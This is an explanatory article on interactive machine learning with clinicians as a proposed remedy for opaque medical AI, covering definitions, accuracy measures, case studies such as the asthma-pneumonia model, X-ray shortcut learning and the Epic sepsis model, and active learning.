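# Interactive machine learning with clinicians as a remedy for opaque medical AI

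## What interactive machine learning is, and what makes a medical model opaque

Interactive machine learning (iML) is machine learning in which a person repeatedly influences the algorithm while it learns, sees the effect and responds. In medicine that person is usually a clinician, such as a radiologist who corrects a model's readings of scans and sees how its next readings change. The common alternative, automatic machine learning (aML), runs without human intervention once it has the data and any labels. In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016), Andreas Holzinger defined iML for medical computing and argued that doctors' experience could help where data are scarce or complex. He and others also recommend iML as a remedy for medical models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, which they consider unsafe.

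### How a model learns, and where people come in

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output using a rule learned from data rather than written by hand. For example, to build a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, a hospital might collect several thousand old X-rays and have radiologists label each one as pneumonia or no pneumonia. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output for each image with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. The trained model can then compute a score for a new, unlabeled X-ray, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is called a prediction, although it concerns the patient's present state and not the future. The hospital still has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as pneumonia.

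Holzinger sorts machine learning into four pipelines according to what people contribute and when. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled raw data, such as groups of patients with similar gene activity. In supervised learning, as in the pneumonia case, people provide labels or select the features that the algorithm may use, and the algorithm learns to predict the label from the input. Semi-supervised learning combines the two by extending the labels of a few cases to similar unlabelled ones. In the interactive pipeline, an expert takes part in the learning phase, influencing step by step quantities such as the distance measure (how the algorithm calculates the similarity between two patients) or the cost function (how heavily it penalises each kind of error).

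One of Holzinger's examples is a method that Awasthi and colleagues designed for sorting data into groups. The user looks at a first grouping and asks the algorithm to split one group or merge two. The algorithm changes only that part of the grouping and shows the result, and the user makes further requests until the grouping is satisfactory.

Holzinger counts machine learning as interactive if human input reaches the algorithm during learning. A radiologist who labels ten thousand X-rays before training does not meet this test, though she may work far more hours than the user of an interactive method. Her work ends before the algorithm starts, so she cannot see how her labels affect the model and respond. An expert's check of the results at the end is not enough either, because Holzinger allows for that check even in fully automatic pipelines.

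Labels can pass that test if they are given in rounds. In active learning, which Holzinger counts among the roots of iML, the algorithm selects cases for the expert to label, often those it is least certain about. It trains on these labels and then selects more cases.

Holzinger's formal definition of interactive machine learning is broader than his diagram. It covers algorithms that interact with agents, which may be programs or people, and "can optimize their learning behavior through these interactions". Read literally, it would include two programs that train each other without a doctor. For medicine, the relevant version is the pipeline in his diagram, which includes a human expert.

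### Where the idea came from

Doctors worked with learning systems in a similar way before the term iML existed. *ASSERT* (Shyu and colleagues, 1999) described a "physician-in-the-loop" system that helped doctors with a puzzling lung scan find similar-looking past cases and their diagnoses. Software of the time could not outline the diseased regions, which often lack sharp edges, so a physician outlined them by hand. *Content-Based Retrieval from Medical Image Databases* (Brodley, Kak and colleagues, 1999), which describes the same team's work, reports that this took a few seconds per image. The computer then calculated 125 measurements of texture, shape and grey level, searched for the subset that best separated the diseases, and displayed the four closest matches.

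The system's developers at Purdue University report that 11 physicians diagnosed a set of images with and without it and were twice as accurate with it. The system would also fail Holzinger's test, because physicians supply outlines as data when an image goes into the archive and when somebody submits a query, but take no part in the search for useful measurements.

The name came from elsewhere. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, credit Fails and Olsen with introducing it to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, start the story slightly earlier, with Ware and colleagues, who had experts in a subject build classifiers themselves. (A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories.)

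Fails and Olsen, in *Interactive machine learning* (2003), proposed a cycle of training a classifier, viewing its output and correcting it. Their tool, Crayons, let interface designers do this by painting on pictures. Knox's course slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce a page of the paper that follows one such session. The user paints a few strokes on a hand and a few on the background. The first classifier assigns too much of the picture to the background, so the user paints more skin where it failed. The second finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin, which one more correction fixes. Crayons was designed to train quickly because the user was waiting for the result, whereas classical methods could take days to train without much harm.

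Amershi and colleagues generalised the pattern, describing iML updates as rapid, focused on one aspect of the model, and incremental, meaning that no single update changes the model drastically. They contrast this with a project in which specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists. The biochemists criticised each grouping at a meeting, and the specialists recomputed everything for the next one. The biochemists influenced the model, but slowly and through intermediaries.

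This description covers more people than Holzinger's medical experts. The most familiar example in *Power to the People*, by Amershi and colleagues, is the recommender system, such as Netflix's film suggestions, which change as the viewer likes or dislikes titles. A viewer may only want something to watch and not intend to teach the system. Knox, who co-wrote the paper, is stricter in his slides and requires that the person provide input intentionally, in the role of a teacher.

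Authors also differ over what the input may be. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, include labelling further examples, adjusting the algorithm's settings, and adding or deleting features. In medicine, *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* includes experts correcting the labels of wrongly classified cases or adding new ones. Human-in-the-loop machine learning is a still broader term. As Maadi and colleagues use it, it covers human involvement at every stage, including data preparation, so it includes one-off labelling before training.

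### The learning loop and the decision loop

"Human in the loop" is ambiguous in medicine because it can refer to two loops. In the learning loop, clinicians' input changes the model. In the decision loop, a clinician reviews, accepts or overrides the model's output for a particular patient.

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man has a shadow on his chest scan. A model gives the shadow a score of 0.8 for cancer, above the hospital's threshold, and recommends a biopsy. The radiologist sees the same shadow at the same size on a scan from six years ago and concludes that it is an old scar, so she overrides the recommendation and books a follow-up scan. In this process, called the decision loop, her correction changes the man's care but not the model. If she is right, she has spared him a biopsy, but the next patient with such a scar will get the same high score.

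Suppose the hospital's system also has a learning loop. The radiologist outlines the shadow, marks it as a scar and submits the correction. The algorithm updates the model and shows her new scores for this scan and several similar ones. The man's score has dropped to 0.3, but so has the score of another patient, who has a small tumour beside an old scar. She corrects that case too, and the algorithm updates the model again. Her corrections do little for the man, whose care she had already settled. They are meant to help later patients, but will harm them if they are wrong.

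A system can have either loop without the other. A hospital may buy a model that never changes after delivery and require a doctor to confirm every output, which is a decision loop without a learning loop. Pathologists may also teach a model interactively for months and then let it sort samples overnight with nobody reviewing the individual results, so it has no decision loop. Evidence about one loop is therefore not evidence about the other. For example, a study in which doctors catch a fixed model's mistakes doesn't show whether their teaching would have improved it.

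The medical literature does not distinguish between the two. *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* uses "human-in-the-loop" for the decision loop, in which a system highlights suspicious cases and a clinician makes the final decision. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* uses the same phrase for both supervision of individual predictions and feedback that adapts the model. *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop* also combines the two, since the doctor's knowledge goes into the system and the knowledge the system extracts then assists the doctor.

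### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque, or a black box, if its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three possible reasons: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, users' lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms.

Medical models can be opaque in three ways, and all three occur in hospitals. A vendor may sell a risk score and refuse to disclose the formula, even though it could be a sum of ten terms that any doctor would understand. A nurse may have to act on the output of a published statistical model that the hospital's statistician understands but the nurse does not. A deep neural network, a model that passes its input through many layers of calculation, may have millions of parameters, and its makers can publish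 all of them and still be unable to follow how a given scan led to a given score.

Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. A contract or a law can end secrecy, and a course can help the nurse, but the neural network remains complex even after full disclosure to a fully trained reader. Holzinger also hopes that iML moves a black box towards a "glass-box". To assess that claim, one has to ask which kind of opacity the clinician's involvement is supposed to remove.

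There are two broad ways to deal with complexity. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. For example, a score might give two points for a fever, one for an age above 65 and three for low blood oxygen, and advise admission at four points or more. A doctor can redo the sum and see that the score would not have advised admission without the low oxygen. The model needs no separate explanation, though the doctor may still ask why low oxygen is worth three points rather than two.

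The other way is to keep the complex model and use a separate method to explain its output afterward, which is called a post-hoc explanation. *Real-world data mining meets clinical practice* gives the example of SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which assigns each input a share of the credit for the prediction. For one patient, it might attribute most of a high score to blood pressure and a little to age. Another approach is to train a small, readable model to imitate the large one and read that instead.

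Such an account may not match the large model's computation. If the small model agrees with the large one on 95 patients out of 100, its account is wrong for the other five, and even for the 95 it may have computed the same answer differently. *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* notes that many explanations of this kind are approximations and do not establish cause and effect.

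### Counting a model's errors

Whether a model works is a separate question from whether anyone can understand it. Claims about accuracy rest on a few measures, all calculated from a simple count. Suppose a model examines 100 patients, 20 of whom have cancer.

| | Model flags cancer | Model does not flag cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has cancer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Patient has no cancer | 8 | 72 | 80 |
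| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Computer scientists call this recall. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 16 of 24, or about 67%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

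$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low. A model that flagged all 100 patients would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. Their ordinary average is 0.60, but F1 is only 0.33. F1 ignores the 72 patients whom the model correctly did not flag, so it can hide a difference that matters to healthy people.

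These four figures depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the model might find 19 of the 20 cancers but raise false alarms for 24 of the 80 healthy patients. Sensitivity would then rise to 95% and specificity would fall to 70%. AUC, the area under the curve, summarises performance over every possible threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms among healthy patients as the threshold moves. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. With 20 sick and 80 healthy patients, there are 1,600 such pairs. If the sick patient has the higher score in 1,440 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A hospital can still pick a poor threshold for a model with a high AUC.

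Precision also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the same model is used, with the same threshold, in a screening programme where 20 out of 1,000 people have cancer. If sensitivity and specificity hold, it still finds 16 of the 20, but it also raises 98 false alarms among the 980 healthy people. Precision drops from 67% to 14%, so a doctor who learned in the clinic to take the alarms seriously will be wrong about most of them.

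## The case that automatic black-box models are unsafe in medicine

Holzinger and others who propose interactive learning list several drawbacks of automatic models, such as their need for large amounts of data, computing power and engineering work. They call the lack of transparency an essential drawback in a life-critical field like medicine. They grant that "black box" is not quite accurate, since researchers understand the mathematical principles behind these models, but argue that the models are still too complex to follow. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers rather than explicit statements about diseases, so a doctor can't look inside it and read why a patient got a high score.

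Written out in steps, the case against letting such models decide alone is as follows.

1. Errors in medicine can be grave.
2. Models learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical bearing on it. They also fail under dataset shift, when the patients or equipment they meet in use differ from those in the training data.
3. The users of an opaque model cannot see these faults in time to prevent harm.
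4. Somebody must answer for each medical decision, and nobody can properly answer for a decision whose grounds they cannot examine.
5. Therefore, opaque automatic models should not make medical decisions alone.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, with a 4% increase in mortality. *Real-world data mining meets clinical practice* points out that underestimating a patient's risk is much more dangerous than overestimating it, and common measures of accuracy can hide this difference because they weigh both errors equally. A model's mistake can also be repeated at every hospital that uses the model, so it can affect many more patients than one doctor's misconception.

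The evidence for premises 2 and 3 comes mostly from a few well-known cases. The cases differ in how people found the fault and how opacity was involved.

### The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional method that adds up a weight for each feature. The project also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

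The researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next project meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home, even though their lower death rate depended on that care.

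The researchers then decided against using the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, but they inferred this from the readable rules and do not report that anyone found it in a network. The researchers knew several ways to fix the problem, such as removing asthma from the data, but they worried that there might be similar patterns nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and therefore look safe to send home.

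Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues checked this worry by training a readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 features per patient. The model adds up separate contributions to the risk, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

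The fault came from the data, which recorded how patients fared with treatment, while the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it. Opacity did not cause the fault, because the logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well. But the researchers could find and change the weight for asthma in the logistic regression, whereas the pattern would have stayed hidden in the neural network.

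A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the fault either. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk scored higher. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The case therefore strongly supports premise 3, that users cannot see the faults of an opaque model. It gives weaker support to premise 2, since asthma is medically relevant to pneumonia and is not a shortcut in the strict sense. It is also a near miss, since the networks harmed no patient.

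### X-ray models that recognised the source of the picture

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that read chest X-rays still work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

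Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of which had a pneumonia label, than in the NIH images, where the figure was 1.2%. When the researchers pooled the two collections, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it, and in most such pairs, choosing the patient from Mount Sinai gives the right answer. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which ignores the X-ray, and it achieved an AUC of 0.861. The rule can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and the network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

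To exploit the difference, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

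The second network could recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have used that information. To test whether it did, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. They trained a new network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
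|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the networks scored higher at the hospitals that supplied the data and lower in Indiana. Groups with more pneumonia at the NIH showed a similar gap. Of all the cases, this is the best evidence for premise 2, because the researchers created the shortcut and observed its effect.

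An ordinary test on outside images revealed the failure, but the network's opacity hid the reason for it. The network had almost seven million parameters, and Zech and colleagues describe the available methods for finding which features drove its output as inexact. They found some of the clues only by looking through images by hand. For example, Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards did, and the hospital's archive stored their pictures with black and white reversed. Here too the fault came from the data. The rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia" has the same fault and is completely transparent, so any doctor who read it would reject it. A doctor at Mount Sinai who saw only the network and its AUC of 0.931 would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

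Models for detecting COVID-19 were a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models to see what they learned. As in the published studies, they took their 408 COVID-19 images from an online collection of journal figures and web pictures, and their 112,120 other images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

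DeGrave and colleagues then used post-hoc explanations to look for the cause. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to an output, often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers tested them by swapping the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This changed the models' outputs significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

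A smaller network and a logistic regression lost as much performance on outside images as the large network did, so a simpler model can have the same fault. But the logistic regression used 1,024 features calculated by a deep network, so no doctor could have read it. The result therefore does not show whether a doctor would have spotted the fault in a readable model.

This case supports premise 2 and complicates premise 3. Researchers did uncover an opaque model's shortcuts, but they used outside data and special methods that a doctor on a ward doesn't have. The case is also a problem for those who reply that testing is enough. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If COVID-19 is more common in men than in women at both the old hospital and the new one, a model that partly relies on sex will pass the outside test while still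 using that shortcut.

Researchers can sometimes find a shortcut before training the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that check whether a particular irrelevant property separates the sick from the healthy in a dataset. Sharpness and contrast both did in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that gathering more images may not help. Zech's network had been trained on a very large number of them.

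### The sepsis model that hospitals could not inspect

Unlike the X-ray models, which were experiments, the Epic Sepsis Model was a product that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released it in 2018. The model computes a risk score for each patient and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's documents had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations,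 about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of these, missed 44, and raised about 160 false alarms.

The two sets of figures differ partly because they define sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis is not wrong but identifies sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Dataset shift also contributed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

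Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the researchers in Michigan objected to the model's opacity. The model was opaque because Epic kept the full formula secret, not because it was complex. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the first version as a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum that a statistician can read. They suggest that it performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. Someone with the full formula could have raised this objection before any patient data came in.

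Secrecy therefore probably helped to hide the fault, and an outside test revealed it without anyone looking inside the model. The case supports premise 2 as an example of dataset shift. It also supports the words "in time" in premise 3, because the Michigan results appeared three years after the release, when the model was already in wide use. But it does little to show that complex models are dangerous.

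Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first in August 2025. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. At the worst of the four, the first version had an AUC of 0.65, close to the Michigan figure that had caused alarm in 2021. The weakness was already public, so opacity can't explain why hospitals kept the model.

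The second version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This complicates the argument that opacity makes models unsafe, because the second version is a large collection of decision trees, which is harder to follow than the weighted sum it replaced. Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients, so the trees may not account for all of the improvement. The AUC figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases depending on the site.

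The new version still had faults that a hospital could easily overlook. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without checking might miss many more patients than it expected. Even at the right threshold, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

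### How much of the danger comes from opacity

The faults in these cases came from data that mixed up treatment with risk, data that mixed up hospitals with diseases, and questionable choices of predictors and definitions, not from opacity. Transparent models can have all of the same faults. The argument therefore depends on premise 3, particularly on whether somebody would notice the fault early enough.

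Reading the model was decisive only in the asthma case, where an ordinary test would have missed the fault. Outside tests exposed the other faults, though sometimes late and without revealing the cause. These cases are a good reason not to rely on accuracy figures from the hospitals that supplied the data. They do not establish that unreadable models must stay out of the clinic, and some critics reply that sufficiently thorough testing makes reading a model unnecessary. Both weaknesses remain common. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, name opacity and poorer performance at new institutions among the main obstacles to using AI in cancer care.

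None of the cases tests premise 4, that somebody must answer for the decision. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, lists unclear accountability among the barriers to medical AI but does not argue the point. Holzinger and others want people to be able to retrace, on demand, how a machine reached its decision. Suppose a doctor follows a model's recommendation not to admit a woman with pneumonia, and she dies at home. If her family asks why she wasn't admitted, telling them that her score was low is a poor answer unless the doctor can also explain what made it low.

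Holzinger and his co-authors themselves raise a difficulty for this premise when they observe that physicians can make correct diagnoses without being able to explain how they reached them. If unexplained judgement disqualifies a model, it would seem to disqualify many good doctors. A defender of the premise can answer that colleagues can question a doctor, a hospital can retrain her and a court can hold her liable, even if she cannot fully explain her thinking. That answer is reasonable, but it changes the requirement from a readable model to a responsible person, which is also the aim of legal duties of oversight.

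This argument only rules out opaque models that make decisions alone, so it allows ones that advise clinicians. The Epic model sent alerts to staff, who made the decisions, and it still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Having a clinician decide therefore meets the argument's requirement but doesn't guarantee that she will catch the cases the model misses.

### Why rare diseases make the argument stronger

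A model trained on few patients is more likely to learn a coincidence. A hospital might have records of ten people, five of whom have a rare disease, with 4,000 yes-or-no facts about each. A fact that is unrelated to the disease and true of half the population has a 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching the diagnosis in all ten people. Among 4,000 such facts, about four will match perfectly by luck, and an algorithm cannot tell them from a real sign of the disease. With 30 people, the expected number of perfect matches falls to about four millionths.

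This is an example of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data closely but does badly on new patients. *Real-world data mining meets clinical practice* warns that scarce data and rare outcomes both make it more likely, and that they tend to occur together in medicine. In one of its examples, researchers tried to predict what oxygen treatment COVID-19 patients would need next. They had more than 14,000 records of 1,040 patients, but so few needed a breathing tube that the algorithm had trouble learning when that would happen.

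Small samples also make a model's errors harder to detect in testing. If a model finds 8 out of 10 patients with a rare disease, its sensitivity in the sample is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100 patients, the interval would be about 71% to 87%. Zech and colleagues had 3,807 images from Indiana, but only 39 cases of pneumonia, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some drops in performance for that reason.

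Models for rare diseases are the most likely to be wrong and the hardest to test reliably, so being able to read them matters more. A doctor who sees that a score depends on the day of the week can reject it without data from more patients. She may not be able to rule out a coincidental link that sounds medically plausible, such as one with slightly low sodium.

### Whether it carries over to large language models

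Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. A doctor can describe a patient to one and ask for a diagnosis. Aldosari notes that these models have shown medical knowledge, but also raises concerns about errors of fact and reasoning, invented content and unsafe recommendations. Premises 1 and 4 apply to them, and they can also learn shortcuts from text.

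Premise 3 needs more thought, because a language model can write out its reasoning for the doctor to read. Suppose a referral letter describes a man with a cough and weight loss, and its heading names a cancer clinic. The model suggests lung cancer and writes a sensible paragraph about the cough and weight loss, but it might not have suggested cancer without the heading. The paragraph is another output of the network and doesn't have to match the computation that led to the diagnosis, so it can have the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation.

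The doctor could delete the heading and ask again, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on their X-rays. If the diagnosis changes, the heading affected it, regardless of the model's explanation. But she has to suspect the heading first, and a convincing explanation makes that less likely. A language model may be more dangerous in this respect than an X-ray model that outputs only a number, because a number does not look like an explanation.

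Unlike a bare score, the written reasoning lets a doctor catch errors such as a wrong drug dose or a symptom that the patient never had. She can check whether the stated reasons are true and whether they support the diagnosis, but she can't tell from reading alone whether the model would have reached the same diagnosis without them.

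## The case for interactive machine learning, and how clinicians teach a model

If opaque models should not make medical decisions alone, hospitals need an alternative. Holzinger proposes models that clinicians help to train. Most of his reasons are grounds for expecting a more accurate model, and only one, that experts can retrace a decision, concerns opacity.

### What clinicians are supposed to add

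Holzinger argues that people can learn a pattern from a few examples, whereas automatic methods need many. His example is CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes and affects about 5 in 100,000 people, so a hospital that serves a million people could expect only about 50 patients in its area. A specialist can partly make up for the shortage of data by telling the algorithm what to ignore. In the earlier example of ten patients and 4,000 recorded facts, a neurologist who ruled out 3,900 irrelevant facts would cut the expected number of lucky matches from about four to about 0.1. But she might also rule out a real sign that medicine has not yet recognised. She may also have seen few cases of CADASIL, so much of her advice has to come from textbooks and related diseases.

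Interaction might also capture diagnostic skill that doctors can't explain. A dermatologist can look at a mole and say whether it worries her, even if she can't state rules for a program to follow. Holzinger hopes that algorithms can learn this "instinctive" knowledge from doctors. Ordinary supervised learning already does something similar, since she can label pictures without stating a rule. Interaction adds something only if she reacts to what the model does. For instance, she may notice that it flags every mole with a hair across it, a mistake she would not have thought of when she labelled the pictures. But learning this kind of skill may not make the model transparent, because a skill she can't put into words may be just as hard to explain once a model has acquired it.

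Another reason is context. Holzinger observes that a doctor who admits a patient takes in the whole situation at a glance, and some of what she sees may not be in the record. Suppose two 80-year-old women have identical records, but one has just lost the husband who managed her medicines. The doctor considers her high-risk and corrects the model's low score. Because the records are identical, the algorithm can only raise both women's scores or neither. To teach the model the difference, the doctor has to get a new item added to the record, such as whether anyone at home helps with medicines. Otherwise she can use her knowledge only in the decision loop, by overriding the score for this one patient.

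Human guidance may also shorten searches that are too large for a computer. There are about 52 trillion ways to divide 20 patients into groups. If a doctor can say that two of them belong together, about 5.8 trillion remain, and further hints reduce the number again. Many problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning roughly that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. Holzinger's other examples are protein folding and the anonymisation of patient records. Before a hospital releases records, it may have to blur details until each patient looks the same as several others, and somebody has to judge what an attacker already knows. For example, a person who knows the area may realise that its only dentist is easy to identify.

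Hints don't guarantee the best answer, because a wrong hint can exclude it. Holzinger acknowledges that the result may be merely acceptable to the user. His example of Foldit, an online game whose players search for protein structures, is also dated, because AlphaFold, an automatic model from Google DeepMind, has since become a standard tool for predicting those structures.

The remaining reason concerns opacity. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, writes that interactive learning lets experts re-enact and retrace a model's results on demand and check whether they are plausible. He also wants a human in the loop for social, ethical and legal reasons. If a hospital logs every correction, it can find out which doctor taught the model what, and when. Such a log might explain why the model changed, but not why a particular patient got a high score, because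 correcting a neural network doesn't reduce its millions of parameters. Methods in which doctors correct a model's explanations or concepts address that problem more directly.

Holzinger wrote in 2016 that there was little quantitative evidence that interactive learning is effective or efficient, and practically none about how interaction improves an algorithm. He suggested this was partly because such experiments are hard to repeat, since researchers can copy data and algorithms but not people. In 2021 he added that a human in the loop can help "sometimes, of course not always". His reasons for favouring interactive learning are therefore best read as hypotheses that can be tested by comparing it with automatic learning. They also depend on how the doctor teaches the model, because answering yes or no conveys much less than redrawing a tumour.

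### Active learning: labelling the uncertain cases

An active-learning algorithm needs a rule for choosing which cases the clinician should label. A common one is to choose the case with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If the model gives a patient a probability *p* of having the disease, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

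Entropy is 0 if the model gives one answer a probability of 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5, as with a fair coin. Suppose a model that has learned from a few labelled scans produces these probabilities of cancer for three unlabelled ones:

| Predicted probability | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.515 + 0.30 × 1.737 | 0.88 bits |
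| 0.52 | 0.52 × 0.943 + 0.48 × 1.059 | 1.00 bits |

The algorithm queries the scan with a probability of 0.52, which means that it shows the scan to a radiologist, who labels it as cancer or no cancer. The algorithm then retrains the model with the new label, recalculates the probabilities for the remaining scans and picks the next one. The radiologist does not choose which scans she labels.

With two possible answers, the rule means choosing the case whose probability is closest to 0.5. Entropy is more useful when there are several possible diagnoses. If a model gives three diseases probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, the entropy is 1 bit. With 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, it is 1.5 bits, although the highest probability is the same.

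A laboratory test can take the place of the human expert in the loop. In one of Holzinger's examples, researchers looked for chemical compounds that bind to a target molecule. The algorithm selected a small batch of compounds, a laboratory tested them, and the results determined the next batch. The method suits this problem well because a laboratory test gives a fairly definite answer, which a clinician often can't.

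A weakness of the entropy rule is that it relies on the model's own probabilities. A network that has learned to treat a hospital's metal marker as a sign of pneumonia might give a healthy patient's X-ray a 0.95 probability of the disease. The entropy is low, so the algorithm is unlikely to query the image, and the radiologist may never get the chance to correct the error. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) similarly argues that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that their confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar data. A system that relies on this confidence will interrupt clinicians over unusual but easy cases and let confident errors through.

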